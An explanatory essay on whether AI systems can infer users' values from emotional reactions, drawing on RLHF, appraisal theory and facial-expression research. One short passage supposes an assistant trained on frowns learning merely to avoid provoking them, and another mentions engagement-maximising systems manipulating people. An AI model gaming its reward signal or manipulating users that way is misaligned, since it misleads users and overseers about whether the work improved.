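# Can an AI system infer a user's values from their emotional reactions?

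## The question and the assumptions behind it

People react to AI systems in many of the ways they react to each other, such as by frowning, laughing or typing in capitals. An emotional reaction is a user's observable response to an event, which may show in their face, tone of voice, wording or emoji. Such reactions are called affective feedback when an AI system uses them as information about how well it is doing. Several companies and research groups work with affective feedback, and some hope it will teach AI systems what people want better than ratings do. A more ambitious hope is that reactions could reveal what a person values.

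Suppose a user asks an assistant to shorten a letter of condolence they wrote to an old friend, and the webcam records a frown when the shorter version appears. The assistant may have cut the sentence about a fishing trip that was the user's reason for writing, in which case it should put the sentence back. Or the letter may still be too long for the card, in which case it should cut more. The frown may also have nothing to do with the wording. The reply may have taken half a minute, or the user may be thinking about trains to the funeral and not about the assistant.

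### Why developers want reactions

Developers could ask users directly, and most assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but few people press them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports that in the logs of a Google coding assistant, users rated 0.6% of turns, while the wording of about 8% expressed positive or negative sentiment. Giving a rating interrupts the user's work, and *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that it brings the user little immediate benefit. Frequent requests for feedback can also lower users' satisfaction, according to earlier evidence cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026).

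Emotional reactions are more plentiful than deliberate teaching, and people produce them anyway. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had a simulated taxi learn from the faces of people watching it. They stress that this kind of learning requires no extra effort from people, but they also expect a reaction to carry less information than deliberate teaching over the same amount of time, and to be harder to interpret. Collecting reactions can also threaten privacy. Chang and colleagues warn that research like theirs could encourage companies to track mouse and eye movements without consent.

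Companies have a strong interest in AI that responds to emotion. In 2024 the start-up Hume AI launched a voice assistant that responds to how people sound as well as to their words. eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind has since hired Hume's chief executive, the psychologist Alan Cowen, and several of its engineers. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) describes a Meta device that would record speech and analyse its tone, pace, pauses and breathing.

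### Rewards and reward models

How a developer can use a frown depends on how training works. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and receives a number, called the reward, for the result. The training procedure then adjusts the system so that behaviour with high rewards becomes more likely. Calling the number a reward does not imply that the system enjoys anything.

A video game already has a score, but nobody can write a formula for a good letter of condolence. IBM's *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?* explains that a mathematical definition of "funny" is infeasible, but people can easily rate the jokes that a language model writes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns such ratings into a reward. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that the method could train AI models to play Atari games and move simulated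 robots.

Training needs far more scores than people have time to give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good people will find an output. Usually, people choose between two answers to the same request, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. After enough of these comparisons, it can score answers that no person has read, and developers use those scores as the reward for the system they are training.

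A user's reaction can replace the paid rater's choice. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade users' follow-up messages, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and trained a reward model to predict the grade from the conversation and the answer. A developer could try the same thing with frowns recorded by a camera.

### Emotion, expression and mood

In *What are emotions?* (2005), the psychologist Klaus Scherer defines an emotion as an episode of coordinated changes across most of a person's bodily and mental systems, so a frown alone is not an emotion. These changes are a response to an event that the person evaluates as relevant to a major concern. A concern is anything a person cares about that an event can help or harm. Psychologists call the evaluation an appraisal, and it is often automatic and very fast.

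Scherer counts five components of an emotion. For the user with the letter, they might be an appraisal that something important has gone missing, a faster pulse, an urge to press "undo", a frown, and a feeling of annoyance. The webcam records only the frown, which is the expression component, and the system has to infer everything else about the episode.

Moods are more diffuse than emotions. According to Scherer, they are mostly weak, may last for hours or even days, and often can't be traced to a particular event. So someone who has been gloomy since breakfast may frown at a good letter.

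Other researchers draw these distinctions differently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports broad agreement that emotions and moods are pleasant or unpleasant, and a great deal of disagreement beyond that. Some researchers separate mood from emotion by how long it lasts, others by whether it has a definite object, and a few would abandon "emotion" as a scientific category. Under Scherer's definition, every emotion is linked to a concern, so a state unconnected to anything the person cares about does not count as an emotion. The definition does not settle whether a given frown comes from an emotion, or whether that emotion is about the letter.

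### Preference, goal and value

The word "want" is also ambiguous, because people use "preference" in different senses. For Scherer, a preference is a fairly stable liking for something, or for one thing over another. AI developers often use the word for a single choice between two answers. Cowen uses it more broadly still. In Every's *He Built an AI Model That Can Decode Your Emotions*, he describes a person's preference as "whatever is going to make you happier", more amused or more awestruck. Under that definition, a good enough measure of happiness also measures preferences, so the definition itself removes much of the problem.

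A goal is an outcome a person wants in a given situation, such as a letter that fits on the card and still mentions the fishing trip. It may last only as long as the task.

Values last longer than emotional reactions and apply more widely. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) describes them as beliefs about desirable goals that motivate action. They apply across actions and situations, and people use them as standards for judging what is good or justified. His theory distinguishes ten basic values, including benevolence, tradition, achievement and self-direction. People rank their values by importance, and because most actions serve some values at the expense of others, the trade-off between them guides what a person does. A list of the things someone cares about would therefore leave out much of what matters, because it wouldn't show which ones they give up when two conflict.

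Schwartz also calls values goals, which can be confusing because the two differ in scope. Wanting the sentence about the fishing trip back in this letter is a goal, while caring about loyalty to friends is a value, one the user would normally endorse on reflection. The goal may serve the value, or the user may just be fond of the sentence. The same value could also have led the user to leave the trip out, if they had thought a grieving friend would prefer a much shorter letter.

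Two of Schwartz's observations help explain why emotional reactions look like a promising source of information about values. First, when something activates a value, feeling comes with it. Second, people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and tend to notice them when an action has conflicting implications for things they cherish. A flash of annoyance at the right moment might therefore reveal a priority that a questionnaire may miss because the person has never had to put it into words.

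### A reward to increase, or evidence to weigh

A developer can use the frown in two quite different ways. The first is to treat it as a penalty, giving the assistant a low score whenever a frown follows its answer, so that training makes such answers rarer. Hume AI's launch announcement comes close to this. *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface* promised an assistant that would improve itself from users' reactions by "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". Cowen also criticised ordinary human ratings there as superficial and error-prone, and proposed that AI learn from "proxies of human happiness" instead. The goal is well-being, and Cowen told Every that AI characters should not maximise engagement, because a system built to do so can manipulate people.

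The developer can instead treat the frown as evidence. In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026), a tutor built on a language model receives information about a student's facial movements, as cues to confusion, frustration or engagement, and takes them into account in its reply. The experiment used simulated students, with faces from a collection of real videos. Knowing that a student is confused is useful when explaining something, but this design doesn't require the tutor to make confused faces rarer.

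Cui and colleagues give the evidence use a precise form. They assume that the person has a hidden reward function, $R^{H}$, which assigns a number to what the AI system does according to how well it suits that person. The system cannot observe $R^{H}$. It observes reactions, and the probability of a reaction $x$ depends on both the system's behaviour $\tau$ and the hidden function:

$$P(x \mid \tau, R^{H}).$$

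The system's task is to do well according to $R^{H}$, and the reactions matter only because they help to estimate it. In the reward use, a developer assigns a score $g(x)$ to the reaction, high for a smile and low for a frown, and trains the system to maximise $g(x)$ without using $R^{H}$. The two procedures lead to the same behaviour if people smile exactly when the system does well by them. Otherwise, the behaviour may differ.

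Rewarding emotional reactions and treating them as evidence could easily lead to different judgments of a letter of condolence. A good one may bring its writer to tears. Training that rewards smiles would count those tears against the letter, whereas a system that took them as evidence could conclude, given the letter's purpose, that the wording was right. The two uses also differ when the cause of a reaction is uncertain. A penalty for frowning is the same size whether the user frowned about the missing fishing trip or the trains. A system that treats the frown as evidence has other options, such as asking the user whether something important has been lost.

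Many projects use people's reactions both as evidence of their preferences and as a training signal. Chang and colleagues recorded people's mouse and eye movements as they read two answers, and used these records to predict which answer each person preferred. They then trained language models on the predictions.

### Six assumptions

Inferring a user's values from their frown, and continuing to make such inferences after a system has trained on frowns, requires six assumptions.

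1. The emotion arose from how the output bears on a concern. The user is annoyed because of what the shortened letter does to something the user cares about. Annoyance at the half-minute wait would not qualify, since it concerns the service and not the text, and neither would worry about the trains. Timing makes this harder to establish, because people may react late or in anticipation, as Cui and colleagues note.

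2. The expression shows the emotion. The frown comes from displeasure, and not from concentration or from light on the screen. The corresponding assumption about a smile is that it shows satisfaction, where Cui and colleagues list encouragement, amusement and frustration as alternatives.

3. The user did not shape the expression for the observer. Someone who knows that the camera is on might scowl harder to get a quicker correction, or smile out of politeness. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes a close relative of this among users of recommendation platforms, who now deliberately alter behaviour that designers once regarded as natural, in order to steer what the platform shows them.

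4. The emotion and the event together pick out the goal. Grant that the user is displeased, sincerely, and about the letter. The system must still work out which goal the letter has frustrated. "Keep the fishing trip" and "make it fit on the card" are both compatible with everything so far, and they call for opposite edits.

5. The goal reflects a value. The user wants the fishing trip back because of something lasting, such as loyalty to a friend, and would stand by it on reflection. The goal could also come from habit or tiredness, or from a wish to be done with a painful task.

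6. The link survives training on the reaction. Suppose that frowns do follow bad edits today. A developer then trains the assistant to avoid frowns, and frowns become rarer. Assumption 6 is that the letters have improved, and that the assistant has not merely learned to present its edits in a way that keeps people from frowning.

How many of these assumptions a project needs depends on its purpose. An assistant that only has to repair the letter doesn't need assumption 5, and it doesn't need assumption 6 either if nobody trains it on frowns. Hume AI's guiding principle, which it traces to the philosopher David Hume, is that emotions should guide the algorithms that serve our preferences. This principle requires assumption 5 only if "preferences" includes lasting values. A system that uses the reaction purely as a reward draws no conclusion about the user, but it still depends on most of the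 six assumptions because its developer relied on them in deciding that fewer frowns mean better letters.

Reactions can be useful even if each assumption sometimes fails, but small chances of failure add up. If assumptions 1 to 5 each held in nine cases out of ten, independently, all five would hold together in about 59% of cases ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). Nine in ten is only an illustration, and the real figures surely vary with the person, the task and whatever else the system can observe. For example, a user who frowns and then types "put the fishing trip back" has settled assumption 4.

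## Appraisal theory, and whether the kind of emotion shows which goal is at stake

If the user with the letter types nothing, the assistant has to infer what they wanted from their frown. Knowing the kind of displeasure would help, because someone who is angry about the shortened letter seems to be in a different situation from someone who feels sad or guilty about it. According to appraisal theorists, people feel different emotions because they evaluate events differently, so an observer who can tell anger from guilt learns something about the user's evaluation. But anger and guilt differ mainly in who the user thinks is responsible, which doesn't show what the user wanted.

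### How an appraisal produces an emotion

The same event can provoke very different emotions. Klaus Scherer asked more than 3,000 working adults in different countries to imagine overhearing two friends saying unpleasant things about them at a party. Of these, 42.8% expected to feel anger, 38.3% sadness and 23.8% contempt, while 14.2% thought they would react with good humour (Scherer and Moors, *The Emotion Process*, 2019). Many chose more than one emotion. They picked from a fixed list and only imagined the insult, so the exact percentages matter less than the spread of answers, which a theory that tied each kind of event to one emotion could not explain.

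Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus pioneered appraisal theory in the 1960s. In *Emotion and Personality* (1960), Arnold proposed that people judge, immediately and usually without reflection, whether a thing is good or bad for them and whether it is easy or difficult to attain or avoid. Lazarus distinguished judging whether anything is at stake from judging what the person can do about it. Nico Frijda, Ira Roseman, Scherer, and Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins as a team later developed more detailed versions. *Appraisal theories of emotion* (2013), by Moors, Ellsworth, Scherer and Frijda, describes what these versions have in common.

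In their account, the appraisal changes what the person is inclined to do, the state of their body and their expression, and the feeling reflects these changes. These changes can then alter the appraisal, and the process repeats. A user who is annoyed that the fishing trip seems to be missing from a letter may calm down a second later, on noticing that the assistant moved it to the end. A camera that recorded only the first second would capture the user's displeasure, even though the user likes the letter.

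Most appraisal theorists accept that people can evaluate an event on the spot and that an event can also reactivate an evaluation they learned earlier. Some add unlearned responses, such as distress when the ground shakes. Reactivated evaluations make it harder to infer a goal from a reaction. For example, a writer whose former boss always cut the best lines may be annoyed by any shortened draft before reading it, and that annoyance has more to do with the boss than with the draft.

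### The main dimensions of appraisal

Theorists agree on the core appraisal dimensions but differ over the rest. *Relevance* is whether the event affects anything the person cares about. *Goal congruence* is whether the event helps or hinders the person's goals, which separates joy from the unpleasant emotions. *Expectedness* is whether the person saw the event coming. Scherer includes novelty, but Lazarus does not. Most theorists also include certainty, which helps separate fear of what may happen from sadness about what has already happened.

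*Responsibility*, which psychologists often call agency, is whether the person attributes the event to themselves, somebody else or circumstances. *Control* is how far the person can influence the event or cope with its consequences. Lazarus hypothesized, for instance, that people feel fear when an event is relevant, incongruent with their goals and difficult to cope with. *Fit with norms* is whether the event, or someone's conduct, meets social standards or the person's own. Scherer treats this as a separate dimension, whereas Lazarus treats a breach of norms as one way an event can be incongruent with a goal.

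In *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), Ortony, Clore and Collins sorted 22 types of emotion by whether a person is reacting to the consequences of an event, to someone's action or to an object. People judge consequences by their goals, actions by their standards, and objects by their likes and dislikes. Anger combines displeasure at an outcome with disapproval of whoever brought it about. If this is right, a user who is angry at an assistant has both a goal that it frustrated and a standard that it violated.

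In the table below, the goal stays the same while the other appraisals change. In every row, the user wants the letter to include the passage about the fishing trip.

| Emotion | What the user believes | Who is responsible | Control and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | The assistant deleted the passage despite clear instructions | The assistant | The passage has gone, but a complaint may bring it back |
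| Sadness | The laptop broke, and the only copy went with it | Nobody | The passage has gone, and nothing will bring it back |
| Guilt | The user dropped the passage to save time, and the friend deserved better | The user | The passage has gone, and the user could have kept it |
| Fear | The laptop is failing, and may take the passage with it | Nobody | The passage may survive, but the user can do little to save it |

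All four users want the same thing, so people can feel different emotions without having different goals. Cultural differences can also lead people with the same goal to feel different emotions. Moors and colleagues cite research by Imada and Ellsworth, who found that Japanese people are more likely to blame themselves for bad outcomes and feel shame, while Americans are more likely to blame others and feel anger. A system that inferred different concerns from shame and anger could be mistaking a difference in whom people blame for a difference in what they care about.

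### How closely appraisals and emotions go together

The patterns in the table are only typical, and researchers have spent decades measuring how typical they are. Yeo and Ong (2024), in *Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions*, combined 2,634 effect sizes from 309 studies, covering 47 appraisals and 63 emotions. Of the relationships that theorists had predicted, 75% were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.33. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The meta-analysis also found many relationships that nobody had predicted, with an average correlation of 0.27. Emotions broadly go with the appraisals that theorists expected, but each emotion also goes with many other appraisals.

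The next table shows some of the individual correlations from Yeo and Ong's supplement. A dash means the correlation did not differ reliably from zero.

| Appraisal | Anger | Fear | Guilt | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else is responsible | 0.37 | – | – | – |
| The person is responsible | – | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| There is a threat | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Something is lost for good | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.38 | −0.38 |
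| The person has control | −0.12 | −0.30 | – | 0.39 |
| The situation is consistent with the person's goals | −0.31 | – | −0.29 | 0.56 |

Goal congruence, in the bottom row, separates joy from anger and guilt very well. But it hardly separates anger from guilt, because both go with events that hinder a goal to about the same degree. Responsibility separates those two. So an observer who learns that a user feels angry rather than guilty learns mainly whom the user blames.

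Even that conclusion is uncertain for any single reaction. Suppose half of a person's unpleasant experiences make them angry, and somebody else is responsible for half of all their unpleasant experiences. With a correlation of 0.37 between the two, somebody else would be responsible for about 69% of the experiences that made the person angry, compared with 50% if there were no connection. The 0.37 figure is also an average of 49 effect sizes that varied a great deal, so the connection may be much weaker in some settings.

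Self-reports may exaggerate these correlations too, because participants often rate both their emotions and their appraisals, and the two sets of questions can overlap in meaning. The strongest correlation with anger in the supplement is 0.48, for the perception that an obstacle blocks a goal. It is based on only three effect sizes, and one of the measures Yeo and Ong list for this appraisal is a rating of how frustrating the person finds the situation, which is already close to anger. Scherer and Moors raise a related worry that asking people to imagine or recall events may activate their beliefs about which appraisals and emotions belong together.

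Nezlek, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2008), in *Appraisal-emotion relationships in daily life*, relied less on memory by asking 33 people about their current experience nine times a day for two weeks. The participants recorded six emotions and the appraisal that Smith and Lazarus's theory pairs with each, such as blaming somebody else with anger and blaming oneself with guilt. The predicted relationships were stronger than the others, which is good evidence for the theory from outside the laboratory. But many appraisals also went with emotions that the theory does not pair them with, and the strength of the relationships varied somewhat from person to person. Nezlek and colleagues concluded that appraisals and emotions do not correspond one-to-one.

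An average correlation doesn't show whether anger ever occurs without a given appraisal. Kuppens, Van Mechelen and colleagues tested this in *The Appraisal Basis of Anger* (2003) by asking people to recall unpleasant situations in which a particular component of anger was either present or absent. In their first study, 110 Belgian pupils described 305 situations. Some pupils, for instance, were asked to recall three in which nobody else was accountable. The pupils then rated how strongly they had felt anger and other negative emotions.

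For each component $C$ and emotion $E$, Kuppens and colleagues calculated a degree of necessity:

$$\varphi_{\text{necessity}} = \frac{P(C \mid E) - P(C)}{1 - P(C)}.$$

The result is 1 if the component is present whenever the emotion occurs, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Exchanging $C$ and $E$ gives the degree of sufficiency, which is 1 if the emotion occurs whenever the component is present. In the first study, the values for anger generally stayed at or below 0.40. If a component is present in half of all situations, a necessity of 0.40 means it is missing from 30% of the situations in which people were angry. One pupil was angry but not frustrated when friends and relatives started a quarrel with the pupil's ex-boyfriend at a party. Another felt embarrassed, and not angry, when a best friend bullied their teammates.

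The second study corrected some weaknesses of the first. It used wordings closer to those of earlier research, and the participants, 100 university students, described their emotions in their own words before seeing any list. The five components were an obstacle to a goal, someone else's responsibility, unfairness, control, and a wish to express opposition. Again, none was necessary or sufficient for anger, but at least one was present in every situation in which a student had been angry. Anger therefore reliably indicated that at least one of the components was present, but did not reliably indicate any particular one.

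The results for goals are especially problematic for an AI system that tries to infer a user's goals from anger. When Kuppens and colleagues asked the students about obstacles to what they wanted, the answers had little or no relationship with anger. The pupils in the first study had been angrier when they were "frustrated", but that word can describe an emotion as well as a blocked goal. People can get angry without a clear obstacle, so a system cannot even assume that an angry user has a blocked goal.

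### One pattern, many concerns

Better measurement might reduce the looseness in the data, but a deeper difficulty would remain even if every appraisal pattern produced exactly one emotion, because the dimensions of appraisal do not reveal which concern is behind the emotion. In *The Laws of Emotion* (1988), Frijda wrote that every emotion "hides a concern". He had defined a concern in *The Emotions* (1986) as a disposition to desire the "occurrence or nonoccurrence of a given kind of situation". The kind of situation could be anything, from a backed-up file to a friend's good opinion.

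Imagine that a colleague carelessly overwrites your only copy of a file, and that on another day the same colleague mocks you in a meeting. Both events matter to you, both are unwelcome, and you expected neither. In both cases the colleague is responsible, could have acted otherwise and broke a norm, and you could demand that they put things right. You might well be angry both times. One event harmed your work and the other your standing. The argument has four premises:

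1. The kind of emotion a person feels depends on how they appraise the event.
2. Relevance and goal congruence reflect whether an event helps or harms a concern, but not which concern it is.
3. Expectedness, responsibility, control and fit with norms do not identify the concern either.
4. Events that harm different concerns can receive the same appraisal on all of these dimensions.

The same kind of emotion can arise from different concerns, so the kind of emotion alone does not identify the concern.

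Moors and colleagues support premise 1 as a generalisation, holding that the same appraisals usually lead to the same emotions. Kuppens and colleagues found a looser connection, but that doesn't justify inferring a person's concern from their emotion. If emotions depend partly on things other than appraisals, an observer has more possible causes to consider, which doesn't help unless one of those extra causes is the concern itself.

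The questionnaires support premise 2. Yeo and Ong compiled a list of 24 appraisals that should apply in most contexts, drawn from the 47 in their meta-analysis, and wrote a question for each. For goal congruence, participants rate how far the situation "was consistent with what you wanted", but they aren't asked what they wanted, so a participant who wanted the file and one who wanted respect could give the same answer.

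Premise 3 is the most open to challenge, because fit with norms sounds as if it concerns values. One of the 24 questions is about whether the situation was consistent with the participant's personal values, but it doesn't identify those values. Researchers have also rarely studied this appraisal. For anger, Yeo and Ong found only two effect sizes, which averaged 0.09. Oddly, this means people were very slightly angrier when the event was consistent with their own standards. That could be because some measures of this appraisal are about whether the participant's own behaviour was appropriate, and angry people may think theirs was. Either way, two small effects are not enough evidence to infer a violated value from anger.

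A critic of premise 4 could say that no two instances of anger are exactly alike. Moors and colleagues point out that seven dimensions with unlimited gradations allow for an unlimited number of emotions. The mockery might feel more unfair than the lost file, and the file might seem harder to replace than your standing. If measured finely enough, such differences could provide clues to the concern. But a frown probably doesn't reveal all seven dimensions in that much detail. Even precise measurements would provide only clues, because a colleague who destroyed the file out of spite could make its loss feel more unfair than the joke.

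How much the kind of emotion reveals can be put more exactly. Let $E$ be the emotion, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be two concerns that the event may have harmed. Then, by Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(c_1 \mid E)}{P(c_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid c_1)}{P(E \mid c_2)} \times \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}.$$

The last fraction is the odds between the two concerns before the observer knows the emotion. If harm to either concern is equally likely to cause anger, the middle fraction is 1, and the anger doesn't change the odds.

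The frown at the shortened letter is such a case. The user may be annoyed because the assistant cut the fishing trip or because the letter still doesn't fit on the card. Either way, the assistant failed to do something the user wanted and could still fix it, so annoyance is about equally likely in both cases. The event itself is more informative than the frown. If the letter already fits on the card, its length is enough to rule out the second explanation.

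### Emotions that may point to particular concerns

The argument fails wherever some concerns are more likely than others to lead to a certain emotion. Several psychologists have held that this is common. Moors and colleagues note that Lazarus and Roseman include the type of goal among their appraisal dimensions, although Scherer does not. Roseman distinguishes wanting to obtain something good from wanting to avoid something bad. This helps separate joy from relief, but it sorts all human goals into just two groups, and one goal can fit into both. For example, someone who wants the letter to mention the fishing trip also wants to avoid sending one that leaves it out.

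Lazarus went much further in *Emotion and Adaptation* (1991), where each emotion has its own theme. Guilt involves the violation of a moral rule, shame a failure to live up to an ideal, and sadness an irrevocable loss. Anger is a response to "a demeaning offense against me and mine", so it concerns a person's self-esteem or the esteem of others. If Lazarus is right, the overwritten file makes you angry because the colleague treated your work as unimportant. The overwriting and the mockery would then involve the same concern after all.

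Lazarus's reply answers the argument as far as esteem goes, and it makes guilt and shame quite informative. A user who feels guilty about a letter probably thinks they owe the friend something better. But the reply is less useful for anger. If all anger involves esteem, knowing that esteem is at stake doesn't help tell one angry user from another. To repair the damage, an assistant still has to find out whether to restore the file or apologise for the joke. Sadness doesn't narrow things down much either, since people can lose almost anything they care about.

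There is also little direct evidence that anger is always about esteem. Yeo and Ong found only one effect size relating anger to a loss of self-esteem, and it was −0.04, indistinguishable from zero. One result can't refute Lazarus, who also allowed for slights that leave a person's self-esteem intact. The exceptions Kuppens and colleagues collected are a bigger problem for his view, because it is hard to see an offence where nobody else is responsible and nothing unfair has happened.

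In *The CAD Triad Hypothesis* (1999), Paul Rozin and colleagues linked three emotions to three moral codes described by the anthropologist Richard Shweder. They predicted that violations of autonomy (individual rights) would typically lead to anger, violations of community (duties and hierarchy) to contempt, and violations of divinity (purity and sanctity) to disgust. Students in the United States and Japan read descriptions of violations and matched each with one of the three emotion words or one of six facial expressions. Their choices generally followed the prediction, and so did the faces that American participants made in response to the descriptions.

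This helps an observer, because disgust at a story written by an AI system suggests a different objection than anger does, and the system could revise the story accordingly. But the students were choosing from short lists, which makes emotions look more distinct than they would if people could answer freely. Even a perfect match would only show which of three moral codes had been violated, and one of those codes, autonomy, covers theft, assault and many other wrongs. The hypothesis is also limited to moral violations, and people often get angry at a computer program for reasons that aren't moral, such as when it writes a letter that is too long for a card.

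Jozefien De Leersnyder, Peter Koval and colleagues examined values directly in *Emotions and Concerns* (2018), using two surveys and a study that sampled people's experiences in daily life. When self-focused values such as ambition and success were at stake, people tended to feel emotions that set them apart from others, including anger and pride. Situations involving other-focused values, such as loyalty and helpfulness, tended to go with emotions that bind people together, such as closeness and shame. This pattern appeared both when people recalled a situation and when they reported on their daily lives, so distorted memories are unlikely to explain all of it.

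The work of De Leersnyder and colleagues is the most direct challenge to the argument, because it connects emotions with the kind of concern that would be most useful for an AI system to identify. It also suggests how much the system could learn. Schwartz's ten basic values divide into five self-focused values, including achievement and self-direction, and five socially focused values, including benevolence and tradition. Anger is more likely when a self-focused value is at stake, but it can also occur when a socially focused one is, so seeing anger doesn't rule out any of the ten. Suppose, for illustration, that all ten values are equally likely to be at stake at first, and that anger is twice as likely when the value is self-focused. Seeing anger should then raise the probability of each self-focused value from 10% to about 13%.

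A clue of that size could be useful if a system combined many of them, but it would be a poor basis for deciding what a particular user values. In the case of the letter, it would be misleading. The user wants the fishing trip kept in the letter out of loyalty to a friend, which is an other-focused value, but the assistant's careless deletion is more likely to provoke annoyance than closeness or shame. Here the emotion depends more on who the user thinks is responsible than on the value.

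Some emotions therefore reveal much more than others about which goal is at stake. Guilt implies that the user has fallen short of one of their own standards, and disgust often suggests contamination or indecency. Anger can follow from almost any frustrated concern, as long as there is someone or something to blame. Users can blame an AI system for its mistakes, so many of their negative reactions to it are likely to be anger, which is less informative.

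### Whether emotions have fixed patterns at all

Constructionists, who hold that emotions emerge from more general mental processes, would question the whole attempt to infer concerns from emotions. Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that a person experiences anger when they categorise changes in their body, together with the situation, as anger. James Russell starts from feelings that vary in how pleasant and how active they are, and treats "anger" as a label for loosely related episodes. Neither view requires all cases of anger to share a pattern of appraisals, bodily changes or expressions. If so, a system that has correctly labelled a user as angry can infer less about the user's evaluation than appraisal theorists assumed. Two users could appraise the same letter in the same way but describe their feelings differently, because they have learned to use the word "anger" differently.

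The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because appraisal theorists are themselves divided. Moors (2014), in *Flavors of Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, describes two broad versions of the theory. In Lazarus and Roseman's version, each emotion has a fixed pattern of appraisals that is the same for all people and cultures. In Scherer's version, each appraisal directly affects a person's inclinations, body and expression, and there may be as many emotions as there are combinations of appraisals. Scherer's version doesn't require a standard pattern for anger, and it allows people to differ in how their appraisals lead to action. It has so much in common with constructionism that Moors (2017), in *Integration of Two Skeptical Emotion Theories*, combined a theory of this type with Russell's constructionist theory.

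The remaining dispute is largely about causes. Appraisal theorists typically hold that appraisals cause the other parts of an emotion. Many constructionists downplay this influence, and Russell accepts it but thinks it is weaker than appraisal theorists claim. Moors replies that the critics rely on mental causes of their own, such as categorisation, and finds it puzzling that they accept these but reject appraisal. Moors concedes that the causal claim is hard to test. Nobody can observe an appraisal directly, researchers disagree about which episodes count as emotional, and most appraisal theorists allow that emotions sometimes arise without an appraisal.

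The findings of Kuppens and colleagues and of Nezlek and colleagues count against the version with fixed patterns, at least as a strict rule. They leave room for the other version, and for an approach that might suit AI systems better than classifying emotions, which is to estimate the appraisal directly. For example, if goal incongruence tends to tense the muscle that draws the eyebrows together, a frown could be evidence of an obstacle whether or not the user is angry. Moors recommends testing specific hypotheses of this kind. Skipping the emotion label would remove one unreliable step, but the system could still estimate only that something is in the user's way, not what the user was trying to do. Moors observes that people can become aware of their own appraisals but not of anyone else's. The user may know that the frown was about the fishing trip, but the assistant has to get that information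 from something other than the kind of emotion.

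## What a face or a sentence shows about the emotion behind it

A frown at the shortened letter may not show annoyance, since people also frown when puzzled or when the print is small. Charles Darwin asked in 1872 how well people recognise emotions from faces, and psychologists still disagree, partly because they have used "accuracy" to mean several different things.

### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose a hundred strangers watch a webcam recording of a user, and ninety of them call the user angry. The user may still report feeling only concentration. Even if the user does report anger, the strangers may not know what caused it. Observers' agreement with each other, their agreement with the user's own report, and their accuracy about the cause are separate measures, and observers can do well on one and badly on another.

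The highest accuracy figures come mostly from experiments in which actors pose an emotion and observers name it. Scherer, Mortillaro and colleagues (2018), in *Appraisal-Driven Facial Actions as Building Blocks for Emotion Inference*, cite average success rates of more than 70% for photographs and more than 60% for videos, for six major emotions among Western participants. Success in these experiments usually means naming the emotion the actor meant to portray, which the actor may not have felt. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, complain that researchers have confused how accurately people read a felt emotion with how they respond to an outward appearance. For spontaneous expressions, which are harder to read, *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (2025) gives typical success rates of 15% to 65% for people and 50% to 70% for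 software.

A person's own report of their emotion is a better standard than an actor's intention, though people can have an emotion without noticing it or lack the words for it. Nobody has found a physical measurement that could replace these reports. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues note in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) that when people are angry, their skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Every test of whether a face shows an emotion therefore depends on somebody's judgement that the emotion was there.

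### How often people make the expected face

Barrett and colleagues tested what they call the common view, that each kind of emotion has its own facial configuration, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. An observer can diagnose an emotion from a facial configuration only if the configuration is reliable, meaning that people usually make it when they feel the emotion, and specific, meaning that they seldom make it otherwise.

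The expected faces are not very reliable signs of emotion. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average. The figure varied from 11% to 35% across anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The average correlation between the intensity of the face and the measure of emotion was 0.31.

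*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), a later meta-analysis by the same psychologists, found similar results. The complete expected expression appeared in 13% of cases. Including partial expressions raised the figure to 23%, and the average correlation was 0.30. Because the same people compiled both sets of figures, the close match is not independent confirmation.

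Witkower, Rule and Tracy drew the opposite conclusion from the same data in a comment titled *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. They also think it would have been larger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had included more studies, such as those that compare the same person at different moments.

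Both sides can be right about the numbers, because a correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected but leaves about 91% of the variation in one unexplained by the other. That is a serious problem for an assistant with a single frown to interpret. Studies that compare a person with themselves may be the most relevant, because an assistant that has worked with someone for months could learn how that person looks when annoyed instead of relying on the average face.

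Specificity matters just as much, but researchers know much less about it because most studies don't report how often people make the expected face without feeling the emotion. Some invented numbers show why this is a problem. Suppose a user is angry in 100 out of 1,000 moments and scowls in 25 of those. If the user also scowls in 5% of the other 900 moments, that adds 45 scowls, so only 25 of the 70 scowls, or 36%, come from anger. If the user scowls in just 1% of the other moments, the share rises to 74%, even though the scowl is equally reliable in both cases, appearing in 25% of angry moments.

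Barrett and colleagues mention confusion and concentration as other reasons for scowling. Both are common in people checking a draft, so a writing assistant will probably see many scowls that don't express anger.

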